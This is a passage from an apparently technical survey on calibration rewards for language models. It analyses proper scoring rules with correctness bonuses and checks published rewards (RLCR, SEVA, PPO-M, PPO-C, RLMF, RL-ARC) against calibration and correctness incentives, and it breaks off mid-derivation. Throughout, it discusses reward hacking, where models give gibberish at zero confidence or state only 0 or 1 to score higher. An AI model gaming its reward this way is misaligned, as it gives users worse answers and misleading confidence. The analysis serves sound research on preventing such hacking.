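Damani and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the reward a − (q − a)² keeps both incentives. They extend the result to rewards of the form λa − S(q, a), where S is any proper penalty that meets a condition on λ.

The condition follows directly from the slope of V. Here f(q) = λ − S(q, 1) and g(q) = −S(q, 0), so

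V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) = λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0).

This is never negative exactly when

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1.

The left side is the extra penalty that the scoring rule puts on a right answer compared with a wrong one at the same confidence. The bonus must cover the largest value it can take. (The proof printed in the appendix has two slips. The formula for the honest value adds the expected penalty for wrong answers instead of subtracting it, and the last line for the slope leaves out λ and reverses the signs of the two penalties. The condition itself is right.)

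The main text states the condition as a strict inequality, while the appendix allows equality. The appendix must be correct, because RLCR satisfies the condition only if equality is allowed. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which reaches 1 at p = 0, and RLCR's bonus is also 1. Multiplying the Brier score by k multiplies the difference by k, so a bonus of 1 is at least as large as the difference for every p only if k ≤ 1. Only the ratio of the bonus to k matters, since multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change which response is best.

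The spherical score, another proper rule that Damani and colleagues list, has a difference of

(1 − 2p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

This also peaks at 1 when p = 0, so it needs a bonus of at least 1. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough.

With the smallest bonus that works, V is flat at p = 0 under any proper rule. The extra penalty is largest at p = 0, so a bonus that only just offsets it leaves a slope of zero there. The weak reward for improving answers that are unlikely to be correct is therefore not specific to the Brier score. Increasing λ by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the slope everywhere, including at p = 0. The score lost by misstating confidence stays the same but becomes a smaller part of the total reward.

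Adding a constant bonus to a proper score is an idea much older than language models. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, studied exams in which students give probabilities for answers and score best by being honest. They worked out which scoring systems have this property when the exam lists the possible answers, and showed that a "minor modification" of such a system preserves it when students supply their own. In Tan and colleagues' description of the modification for language models, the respondent gives several answers with a confidence for each and gets a constant extra reward if the correct one is among them. RLCR corresponds to the case of a single answer.

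### Every reward with both incentives

Tan and colleagues characterize all the rewards that work, starting from the pair of functions f and g instead of a bonus and a score. They call a pair non-hackable if it has three properties:

- Interpretability: f(q) rises and g(q) falls as stated confidence rises.
- Proper scoring: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, expected reward is highest at q = p and nowhere else.
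- Best effort: V(p) rises with p.

Proper scoring is the strict form of the calibration incentive, and best effort is the strict form of the correctness incentive. A pair is weakly non-hackable if f and V never fall, g never rises, and no stated confidence does better than the honest one. The plain correctness reward, with f = 1 and g = 0, meets only the weak version because stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

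For functions with continuous first derivatives, their theorem says that a pair is weakly non-hackable if and only if all of the following hold:

1. There is a function h with f′(q) = (q − 1) · h(q) and g′(q) = q · h(q).
2. h(q) ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1.
3. f(0+) ≥ g(0+), where 0+ means the limit as q falls towards 0.

If h is negative everywhere, the pair is strictly non-hackable.

The existence of h is the zero-slope condition from the derivation of V′, since p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0 rearranges to f′(p)/(p − 1) = g′(p)/p. Putting h into the slope of the expected reward at any stated confidence gives

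p(q − 1)h(q) + (1 − p)q · h(q) = (q − p) · h(q).

If h is negative, this slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected reward has a single peak, when the stated confidence is honest (q = p). The size of h(q) measures how steeply the reward penalizes misstatements near q. For the weighted Brier reward, h is −2k at every q.

The condition at 0+ then ensures the incentive to answer correctly, and it distinguishes rewards that are otherwise alike. RLCR's reward and the Brier score alone both have h = −2, so they penalize a misstated confidence identically. Both also have g(0+) = 0, but f(0+) is 0 for RLCR and −1 for the Brier score alone.

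Tan and colleagues show in an appendix that interpretability is redundant. If h were positive at some p, the expected reward would fall as q approached p from below, so honesty would not maximize it. The property is still useful when a model can state only certain values, such as whole percentages. Because the expected reward rises up to p and falls after it, the best allowed value is always the nearest one below p or the nearest one above it.

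Tan and colleagues present their result as a generalization of RLCR's theorem to bonuses that vary with confidence. It does not actually admit any new rewards. Given any non-hackable pair, one can set λ = 1, S(q, 1) = 1 − f(q) and S(q, 0) = −g(q). S is then a proper penalty, and the condition on λ becomes f(q) ≥ g(q) again. Their theorem is nevertheless easier to use, because it replaces a check at every confidence with a check at one end, and it gives a recipe for building rewards. Choose any continuous h that is never positive and has a finite integral from 0 to each q below 1, choose starting values with f(0+) ≥ g(0+), and integrate:

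f(q) = f(0+) + ∫₀^q (x − 1)h(x) dx and g(q) = g(0+) + ∫₀^q x · h(x) dx.

With h = −2 and both starting values at 0, this produces 2q − q² and −q², which is RLCR's reward.

The recipe can also be interpreted in terms of quizzes. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model in advance to answer only if its chance p of being right is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

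Suppose the model states q once, and the trainer treats this as answering every quiz with a threshold below q and abstaining from the rest. The trainer sums the results, weighting the quiz with threshold t by 2(1 − t). A right answer earns the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to q, which is 2q − q². A wrong answer loses the integral of 2t over the same range, which is q². The total is again RLCR's reward, a − (q − a)², which *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives by averaging over thresholds in this way.

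Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable reward is a weighted sum of such quizzes plus a constant, which is f(0+) for a right answer and g(0+) for a wrong one, where f(0+) is at least as large as g(0+). Stating 0 means abstaining from every quiz. An honest model enters only quizzes with a positive expected gain, so its expected reward can't be lower for trying than for abstaining unless the constants penalize right answers. The Brier score alone uses the same quizzes with the same weights as RLCR, but deducts 1 for every right answer.

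## Why the logarithmic score fails and what boundedness explains

No finite correctness bonus makes the logarithmic score completely safe, but the harm shrinks from severe at a bonus of 1 to almost none at a bonus of 10.

### The bonus against the entropy

Add a bonus λ for right answers to the logarithmic score. A right answer then earns f(q) = λ + ln q, and a wrong one earns g(q) = ln(1 − q). With honest confidence, the expected reward is

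V(p) = p(λ + ln p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = λp − H(p),

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain it is whether the answer is right. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at ln 2, about 0.69, when p is one half. The model therefore earns λ times its chance of being right, minus a charge for its uncertainty.

For answers that are very unlikely to be right, the entropy penalty exceeds the average bonus. With λ = 1 and p = 0.01, the bonus adds 0.01 on average and the entropy subtracts 0.056, so the expected reward is about −0.046. Gibberish with a stated confidence of 0 gets exactly 0, which is higher. Most of the penalty comes from the one time in a hundred when the answer is right. Because the model honestly stated 0.01, its score is then ln 0.01, or about −4.6, which outweighs the bonus of 1.

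The slope of the honest value is again f(p) − g(p), which here is

V′(p) = λ + ln(p/(1 − p)).

V reaches its minimum at p = 1/(1 + e^λ). For λ = 1, it falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.313 at p = 0.269, then returns to 0 at p ≈ 0.648, a break-even point that Tan and colleagues also report. Any honest attempt with a chance of success between 0 and 0.648 therefore earns less on average than gibberish.

Under the logarithmic reward, even an answer that is more likely right than wrong can earn less than refusing to answer. A model with p = 0.6, for example, has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. The Brier score with a weight of 2 and a bonus of 1 has the same problem, but only when p is below 0.5. When Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic reward on a guessing task designed to keep the model unsure, the model stopped giving real answers.

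### How quickly a larger bonus helps

Raising λ lowers both the turning point and the break-even point.

| Bonus λ | Turning point | Lowest value of V | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | −0.313 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −0.127 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.049 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | 0.00012 |

The pattern follows from the approximation H(p) ≈ p(1 + ln(1/p)), which holds for small p. Setting this equal to λp gives a break-even point of about e^(1 − λ), so each additional unit of bonus divides the break-even point by about 2.7. The break-even point never reaches zero, because for any λ the slope V′(p) tends to minus infinity as p approaches 0. Some range of very unlikely answers therefore earns less than gibberish.

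When the bonus λ is large, the remaining flaw is tiny. At λ = 5, gibberish earns more than an honest attempt only on questions the model has less than a 1.8% chance of getting right. The gain in expected reward is at most 0.0067, while a right answer given with full confidence earns 5. Tan and colleagues divide this reward by λ, which gives a bonus of 1 and a weight k = 1/λ on the logarithmic score. They suggest that confidence reward hacking is unlikely in practice once k is below about 0.1, or λ is above about 10.

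The flaw matters most when the training questions are very hard. Suppose λ = 5 and a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, stating a calibrated confidence of 0.005 each time. The successful attempt receives a reward of 5 + ln 0.005 = −0.30, and each failed attempt gets −0.005. The only correct answer therefore gets the lowest reward, even though it is the most useful one for training. Under the plain correctness reward, it would get the highest. A developer who expects such problems would need a larger bonus than one whose model already answers a fair share of the questions correctly.

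### Boundedness is not enough

Damani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to boundedness. They write that any bounded proper scoring rule can be used to build a reward like theirs, and that the logarithmic score can reward wrong answers because it is unbounded. But boundedness is not a reliable test for a reward, because some rewards that use bounded scores fail and some that use unbounded scores work.

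The Brier score with a weight of 2 is an example of the first error. Its penalty is bounded between 0 and 2, but a bonus of 1 is too small. Doubling the bonus fixes this. If a penalty always lies between 0 and some number M, the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most M, so a bonus of M is always enough. Boundedness therefore guarantees that some finite bonus works, as Damani and colleagues prove in their appendix, but the bonus in a particular reward may still be too small. Multiplying any strictly proper bounded score by a large enough number makes a fixed bonus fail.

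The spherical score is another bounded rule, and it behaves in the same way. It takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened and divides it by the length of the vector (q, 1 − q). As a reward, where higher is better, it is

q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer and (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one.

Both values lie between 0 and 1. The division turns every stated confidence into a vector of length 1, which is a point on a circle or, with more than two outcomes, on a sphere. It also makes the score proper, because the expected score is the dot product of (p, 1 − p) with that unit vector. This product is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction, which for probabilities happens only at q = p.

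With honest confidence, the expected spherical score is the length of (p, 1 − p), so a bonus of λ gives

V(p) = λp + √(p² + (1 − p)²).

At λ = 1, the smallest bonus that works, V rises from 1 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 1 without falling. If a developer doubles the weight of the spherical score and leaves the bonus at 1, V falls until p ≈ 0.31, and an honest attempt earns less than gibberish until p = 4/7 (about 0.57). This is slightly worse than the result of doubling the Brier score.

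### An unbounded reward that works

Boundedness is not necessary either. Tan and colleagues study a reward that they call the Brier-log hybrid and credit to Sean Wu and colleagues:

f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q).

A right answer receives a reward equal to its stated confidence, q. The reward for a wrong answer is close to zero when q is low and falls without limit as q approaches 1. It is −3.6 at q = 0.99 and −5.9 at q = 0.999, whereas the penalty under RLCR never exceeds 1.

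For a fixed answer, the slope of the expected reward in q is

p − (1 − p) · q/(1 − q) = (p − q)/(1 − q).

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so honesty is the unique optimum. The honest value is

V(p) = p² + (1 − p)(p + ln(1 − p)) = p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and its slope is V′(p) = −ln(1 − p). The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the slope is never negative, and it is positive for every p above 0. The hybrid therefore has both the calibration incentive and the correctness incentive, despite its unlimited penalty.

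The reward is named for how it behaves at the two ends of the confidence scale. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q − q²/2, so a wrong answer earns about −q²/2 and a right one earns q. RLCR's rewards at low confidence are about twice as large, at −q² for a wrong answer and roughly 2q for a right one. When q is close to 1, a wrong answer earns about 1 + ln(1 − q), which is the logarithmic score plus a constant.

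The hybrid also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with p = 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. Under RLCR, both errors lower it by 0.04. A model that is unsure of its chance of being right therefore does better under the hybrid by stating lower confidence. Tan and colleagues call this an underconfidence bias.

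### The penalty for a right answer at low confidence

The logarithmic score has two unbounded penalties. The term ln(1 − q) punishes a wrong answer given with high confidence, and ln q punishes a right answer given with low confidence. Only ln q removes the incentive to answer correctly.

Subtraction shows this directly. Take the logarithmic reward with a bonus of 2, which pays 2 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and subtract the hybrid. The remainder is

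f(q) = 2 − q + ln q and g(q) = −q.

The remainder is also a proper reward, since the slope of its expected value in q is (p − q)/q. A confident error costs at most 1 under it, exactly as under RLCR, and gibberish with a confidence of 0 earns 0. With honest confidence, however,

V(p) = p + p ln p.

The remainder V(p) = p + p ln p falls as p rises from 0 to e⁻², about 0.14, and stays below 0 until p = 1/e, about 0.37. If the bonus is λ instead of 1, V(p) becomes λp + p ln p, which is negative for 0 < p < e^(−λ). A larger bonus shrinks this range, but no finite bonus removes it.

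The logarithmic reward is thus exactly the sum of a reward that works, which includes the entire unbounded penalty for confident errors, and a reward that fails, which includes the entire unbounded penalty for correct answers given with low confidence.

The two penalties push V in opposite directions as answers improve. Suppose a model improves an answer from p = 0.98 to p = 0.99 and states its confidence honestly. Under ln(1 − q), the average penalty for being wrong shrinks from 0.078 to 0.046, because errors become rarer faster than the penalty for each one grows. This adds to the incentive to improve. Now suppose the model replaces gibberish with an answer that has p = 0.01. Under ln q, the average penalty for being right grows from 0 to 0.046, while a bonus of 1 for a correct answer adds back only 0.01 on average.

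A precise version of the boundedness rule would therefore require only that S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the extra penalty for a right answer, has an upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove a corollary that distinguishes scores where this difference is bounded from scores where it is unbounded. The hybrid's difference is bounded above but not below. With a bonus of 1, it is 1 + ln(1 − p), which never exceeds 1 but drops without limit as p approaches 1. The hybrid does not contradict the corollary, under which an unbounded difference may lead to failure but does not have to.

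The condition from Tan and colleagues, which compares f and g as q falls towards 0, leads to the same conclusion. Both tend to 0 for the hybrid. For the logarithmic reward, g tends to 0 but f, which is λ + ln q, tends to minus infinity however large the bonus λ is. A large penalty for confident errors can still make training noisier, but it does not make a wrong answer optimal.

### Repairing the logarithmic score by clipping

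Since the trouble lies at confidences near zero, a developer can remove it by clipping. The training program replaces any stated confidence below ε with ε, and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε, before it calculates the score. The lowest possible reward for a right answer is then λ + ln ε, and the highest possible reward for a wrong one is ln(1 − ε). The correctness incentive holds when the right answer earns at least as much, which means

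λ ≥ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The required bonus is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1, 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 6.9 for ε = 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in ε adds about 2.3, so a fairly small bonus covers a wide range of confidences. Tan and colleagues trace the idea to the "truncated logarithmic scoring system" that Shuford and colleagues described in 1966.

Clipping does almost nothing without a larger bonus. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.001, gibberish earns ln 0.999, or −0.001, instead of 0, and the break-even point barely moves from 0.648. To make a bonus of 1 safe by clipping alone, ε would have to be at least 0.269, the turning point for that bonus. The reward would then treat all confidences above 0.731 as equal and all those below 0.269 as equal, so stated confidence would convey little useful information.

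Bani-Harouni and colleagues also clipped at 0.001 but needed no correctness bonus, because they trained only the stated confidence. A developer who used the same score to train the answer too would need a bonus of at least 6.9.

Tan and colleagues reached a similar result by limiting the confidence levels the model could state. Their model stated a whole number from 0 to 100, and the program added 0.5 and divided by 101, so the lowest possible confidence was 1/202. They also added a bonus equivalent to ln 202, or about 5.3, for right answers. At the lowest confidence, a right answer then earns exactly 0, slightly more than the −0.005 for a wrong one. The model kept its accuracy in their runs with this reward.

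Some implementations clip the score by putting a floor ε under the probability inside the logarithm, but they don't cap the stated confidence q. A right answer then scores ln q when q is above ε, and a wrong one scores ln(1 − q) until 1 − q reaches ε, after which the penalty stops growing. If ε = 0.01 and p = 0.98, stating 0.98 gives an expected score of −0.098, while stating 1 gives a higher one, 0.02 · ln 0.01 = −0.092. Stating 1 raises the score for a right answer to 0, and the floor limits the penalty for a wrong one to ln 0.01. With this floor, a model does best by stating 1 whenever p is above about 0.973 and 0 whenever p is below about 0.027. Clipping the stated confidence at both ends avoids this, because any confidence above 0.99 then gets the same score as 0.99.

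Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaBet* that a floored logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper when a forecast can take any value. They trained a language model to search for news and forecast events such as policy decisions, and used the Brier score, which needs no floor, in their main experiments. Their reward has no correctness bonus. The model gives a probability for every listed outcome and cannot influence which one occurs, so it cannot score well by choosing an answer that is surely wrong and giving it low confidence.

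### What clipping costs

Clipping removes the incentive to be precise outside the range from ε to 1 − ε. Suppose ε = 0.01 and a model correctly estimates that one answer has a 0.99 probability of being right and another has 0.9999. Stating 1 for both earns the same reward as stating the true probabilities, so honesty is still optimal but no longer the only optimum. The stated confidence can be wrong by at most 0.01, which hardly affects calibration error. But it hides the difference between one error in a hundred and one in ten thousand, which may matter to someone who relies on the model for many decisions.

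The Brier score is not much better at this end of the scale. For the more reliable answer, its expected reward is higher at a stated confidence of 0.9999 than at 0.99, but only by about 0.0001. With the unclipped logarithmic score, the difference is about 0.0095, nearly a hundred times as much. Clipping removes part of this main advantage over the Brier score, though a smaller ε keeps more of it.

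The harm from clipping also depends on the scale the model uses. *Rewarding Doubt* used whole numbers from 0 to 10, so clipping changed only the two end values, and all eleven values still earned different rewards.

A bonus of exactly ln((1 − ε)/ε) makes V flat from p = 0 to p = ε. When ε is 0.01, an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns no more than gibberish. A slightly larger bonus removes the tie. Raising λ from 4.6 to 5.1, for example, gives V a slope of about 0.5 over that range.

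The larger bonus also has a drawback inside the range, since it makes confidence a smaller part of the total reward. Misstating confidence by a small amount d lowers the expected reward by about d²/(2p(1 − p)) under the logarithmic score, compared with d² under the Brier score. Dividing the clipped reward by its bonus of 4.6 makes both rewards give 1 for correctness. At p = 0.5, the same misstatement then lowers the expected clipped logarithmic reward by 0.44d², less than half the reduction under RLCR. The clipped reward penalizes small misstatements more heavily than RLCR only when p is below about 0.12 or above about 0.88.

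The clipped reward does more to encourage better answers on hard questions. The table gives the honest value V(p) for five rewards, shifted and scaled so that an answer certain to be wrong earns 0 and one certain to be right earns 1. Shifting and scaling do not affect which answer is best.

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, λ = 1 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
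| Logarithmic, clipped at 0.01, λ = 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Brier, λ = 1 (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Spherical, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Improving an answer from p = 0.1 to p = 0.3 adds 0.14 under the clipped logarithmic reward, 0.08 under RLCR and 0.05 under the hybrid. The gain under the clipped reward is larger partly because it penalizes miscalibration less in the middle of the scale, and a developer could get a similar effect by giving the Brier score a weight below 1.

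## Published confidence rewards put to the two tests

Many published rewards are higher for confident right answers than for hesitant right answers, and lower for confident wrong answers than for hesitant wrong answers. This alone does not make q = p optimal, and rewards with similar formulas can lead a model to state very different confidences.

V(p) assumes honest confidence, so it doesn't show whether a reward encourages correct answers when some other q is optimal. In that case, we need the expected reward at the q that maximizes it. By the same argument as for V, its slope in p is f(q) − g(q) at that q. An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never earns less in expectation if, at that confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

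### Linear and absolute-error terms

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model writes a yes-or-no label with its evidence, its reasoning and a confidence. Most of the reward is for the evidence and the reasoning. A right label earns 0.15, and a separate confidence term adds 0.15q if the label is right and subtracts 0.10q if it is wrong. The expected value of the confidence term is

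0.15pq − 0.10(1 − p)q = (0.25p − 0.10)q.

This is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at one end. The best report is 1 when p is above 0.4 and 0 when p is below 0.4. For example, with p = 0.7, stating 0.7 adds 0.0525 on average, and stating 1 adds 0.075.

The result is even more one-sided for this task because it has only two labels. The more likely label has at least a 0.5 chance of being right, so a model that picks it does best by stating a confidence of 1 every time.

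The term is equivalent to one of Kalai and colleagues' quizzes with a threshold of 0.4, except that the reward or penalty is multiplied by the stated confidence. RLCR's reward adds up quizzes at every threshold, so the stated confidence that maximizes it changes with p. Other coefficients would not give the term this property, because adding αq for a right label and subtracting βq for a wrong one only moves the threshold to β/(α + β).

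The reward still gives the model an incentive to label correctly. Including the 0.15 for a right label, the best expected reward is 0.15p below the threshold and 0.40p − 0.10 above it, and both rise with p. The faulty confidence term is therefore consistent with the improvement in labelling that Yuan and colleagues report, from 64.9 to 69.0 F1.

The absolute distance |q − a|, which is not a proper penalty either, has the same all-or-nothing optimum, with a threshold of one half. The median of an uncertain quantity minimizes the expected absolute distance to it, and the median of a is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below. (Absolute distance is less harmful when the trainer compares q with an estimate of p, such as the share of right answers in a group of samples.)

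Adding a correctness bonus of 1 gives the reward a − |q − a|. The best expected reward is 0 for p up to one half and 2p − 1 above that. It never falls as p rises, but a model gains nothing by improving an answer from p = 0 to p = 0.5.

*LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a confidence to each statement in a longer text. It uses a logarithmic reward because this penalizes miscalibration more strongly than linear and quadratic losses do. But the linear loss also has a different optimum. When a statement is graded true or false, a model generally does not minimize its expected linear loss by reporting its actual confidence.

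### PPO-M and PPO-C

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and use its scores as the reward. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that these reward models favour high stated confidence. They attached a random confidence from 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and from 0 to 3 to an identical copy. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was the rejected one in its pair. Training with such a reward model pushes q up regardless of p.

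PPO-M changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each chosen and each rejected response. They then fine-tuned the reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy of a chosen response and the low-confidence copy of a rejected one. If D is the reward model's score for the high-confidence copy minus its score for the low-confidence copy, the loss is

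−ln σ(D) for a chosen response and −ln σ(−D) for a rejected one, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose a share π of the responses that the reward model cannot tell apart are chosen ones. The average loss is then lowest at D = ln(π/(1 − π)), which is positive exactly when π is above one half. The size of D reflects π accurately, but only the sign of D affects what a reward-maximizing language model does. The language model earns the most reward by stating high confidence for responses that are more likely to be chosen than rejected, and low confidence for the rest. The loss does not train the reward model to favour intermediate confidence for responses of middling quality.

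PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. The training program removes the stated confidence from the response and obtains a score R for what remains. It also keeps a running average m of these scores, giving each new batch a weight of 0.1. The reward is

R + w(R − m)(q − ½), with w = 2.

With this value of w, the formula simplifies to m + 2q(R − m), which is again linear in q. The best report is 1 if the model expects an above-average score and 0 if it expects a below-average one. To compare this reward with the others, suppose R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is 0.6. The expected reward is then 0.6 + 2q(p − 0.6), so the model should state 1 whenever p is above 0.6.

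At q = 0 the reward is m regardless of the response, so a model that expects a below-average score gains nothing by improving the response unless it can raise the score above average. Also, w = 2 is the largest value that keeps the correctness incentive, because with a larger w a worse response would earn more than a better one at q = 0.

Leng and colleagues report lower calibration error with both methods. For Llama-3-8B answering CommonsenseQA directly, ECE was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%, and AUROC hardly improved (0.58, 0.56 and 0.58). The PPO-C model had clearly not reached the optimum of its reward, because a model that stated only 0 or 1 would need a much higher AUROC to get an ECE of 0.046 at this accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model answered only 10% correctly without step-by-step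 reasoning, and its ECE was still 0.80.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues later compared both methods with their own, *Rewarding Doubt*, on TriviaQA. ECE was 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, about the same as the 0.346 of their untrained model, and 0.023 for *Rewarding Doubt*. *Rewarding Doubt* had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained using TriviaQA's answer key, whereas PPO-M and PPO-C were designed to work without one.

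When answers can be checked, researchers now usually combine a correctness reward with a proper score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, uses RLCR's reward as its example of reinforcement learning for confidence. PPO-M and PPO-C are still relevant to tasks where only human preferences are available.

### The overlap between right and wrong answers

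RLCR's reward passes both tests, but Xuan and colleagues wanted to remove the overlap at confidence 0, where right and wrong answers earn the same. They tried two remedies on models that search Wikipedia before answering: the Brier weight of 1/3 and a margin-separated reward,

f(q) = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and g(q) = −β₂q², with β₁ and β₂ positive.

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Xuan and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They also tested the models on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in the training. The table gives accuracy and ECE for two of the models.

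| Reward | 3B model, Natural Questions | 7B model, Natural Questions | 7B model, SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1%, 0.53 | 61.1%, 0.36 | 40.7%, 0.44 |
| Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | 22.3%, 0.09 | 65.2%, 0.22 | 24.4%, 0.05 |
| Brier weight 1/3 | 44.5%, 0.31 | 67.7%, 0.28 | 40.5%, 0.18 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5%, 0.30 | 69.3%, 0.24 | 40.9%, 0.15 |

RLCR's reward gave the lowest calibration error but nearly halved accuracy in two of these three cases. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, although at the optimum an honest attempt always earns a higher reward than a deliberate failure.

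The explanation may be that the models did not state honest confidences. For the 3B model trained with RLCR's reward, ECE and the average Brier penalty on Natural Questions were both 0.091. The two measures are equal when every stated confidence is 0 or 1, so the model probably stated few values in between. If its answer has probability p of being right, such a model receives an average reward of 2p − 1 when it states 1, and 0 when it states 0, even if the answer is right. The reward therefore gives it no incentive to attempt a question when p is below one half.

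With a Brier weight of 1/3, the same model would earn (4p − 1)/3 at full confidence and 2p/3 at zero confidence. Both rise with p, so the model always has an incentive to answer correctly. This fits the results for the 7B model, which lost accuracy on SimpleQA-verified, where it had been right less than half the time, but not on Natural Questions, where it had been right more than half the time. The overlap is thus harmless for a model that states q = p, but it can harm one that has not learned to.

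The margin-separated reward did better than the Brier weight of 1/3 on both accuracy and ECE for all three models on all three datasets, mostly by small margins. Xuan and colleagues conclude that strict separation is essential, but both remedies separate right from wrong answers. In fact, if β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, the margin-separated reward is

(1 + β)a − β(q − a)².

This is a weighted Brier reward with a larger bonus. Dividing it by 1 + β gives a bonus of 1 and a Brier weight of β/(1 + β), so the weight of 1/3 corresponds to β = 1/2. The two remedies differ in kind only if β₁ and β₂ are unequal, in which case the reward no longer makes honesty optimal.

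### Unequal weights on right and wrong answers

Setting the derivative of the expected margin-separated reward to zero gives

β₁p(1 − q) = β₂(1 − p)q, so q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

The right-hand side equals p for every p only if β₁ = β₂. Otherwise, the model does best by stating a confidence whose odds are β₁/β₂ times its odds of being right, p/(1 − p). The correctness incentive holds either way, since a right answer always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one.

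The same is true of any strictly proper penalty S. Give it weight b₁ when the answer is right and b₀ when it is wrong. The expected penalty is

b₁p · S(q, 1) + b₀(1 − p) · S(q, 0).

Dividing by b₁p + b₀(1 − p), which does not depend on q, turns this into the ordinary expected penalty for an answer whose chance of being right is b₁p / (b₁p + b₀(1 − p)). The model does best by stating that number, which equals p only when the weights are equal or p is 0 or 1.

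A developer who doubles the penalty for wrong answers to discourage overconfidence therefore trains the model to state 0.54 when p is 0.7, and 0.82 when p is 0.9. This does less damage than a linear term because the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same, and anyone who knows the weights can recover p.

Besides the Brier-log hybrid, Tan and colleagues construct a family of rewards, Underconfidence-k, that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence while keeping q = p optimal. They test k = 4, for which the function h(q), which sets how steeply the reward penalizes misstatements near q, is proportional to −1/(5 − 4q). The penalty is therefore larger at higher confidences. For an answer with p = 0.7, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.081, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.049.

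### RLMF and RL-ARC

Two rewards from 2026 give the Brier score a weight of 1 and correctness a bonus of 1. A weight of 1 is the largest allowed with that bonus. Both rewards also have other terms that involve q, so meeting the limit is not enough to determine whether they pass either test.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, want stated confidence to match how consistently the model gives an answer. They call their method RLMF. Let s be a measure, from 0 to 1, of how far the model's other sampled responses agree with the answer. For an answer of one sentence, and leaving out constants and the rewards for format, the reward is

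a − (q − a)² − 12(q − s)².

The best stated confidence is (p + 12s)/13, which depends almost entirely on the model's consistency, s. If a model repeats the same mistaken belief in most samples, so that s = 0.9 and p = 0.3, it does best by stating 0.85. Stating q = p is optimal only when s = p. Liu and colleagues intend this, and include the Brier term only to limit the damage to ordinary calibration.

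For a fixed s, the best expected reward rises with p, but the model can change s by changing its answer. The mistaken belief above earns −0.24 at its best confidence, while an odd answer that is certainly wrong and that every other sample contradicts earns 0 at confidence 0. Such an odd answer earns more than any answer whose p is below about 0.49s. So the correctness incentive holds when consistency matches accuracy, but it can fail for answers that a model gives often and usually gets wrong.

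Liu and colleagues ran comparisons in which they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the question set PopQA. Accuracy was 39% with the weights above and 27% without the correctness bonus. They also tried |q − s| in place of the squared distance. Because s is a fraction, |q − s| does not have the all-or-nothing optimum of |q − a|. Still, the model trained with it scored 0.57 on their measure of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the model trained with the squared distance and 0.60 for the untrained model.

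Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number r, its confidence that its reasoning is correct. They start from RLCR's reward and subtract 0.4(q − r)² if the answer is right and 0.15r² if it is wrong. The reward never checks the reasoning itself, so the best r depends only on whether the answer is likely to be right. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

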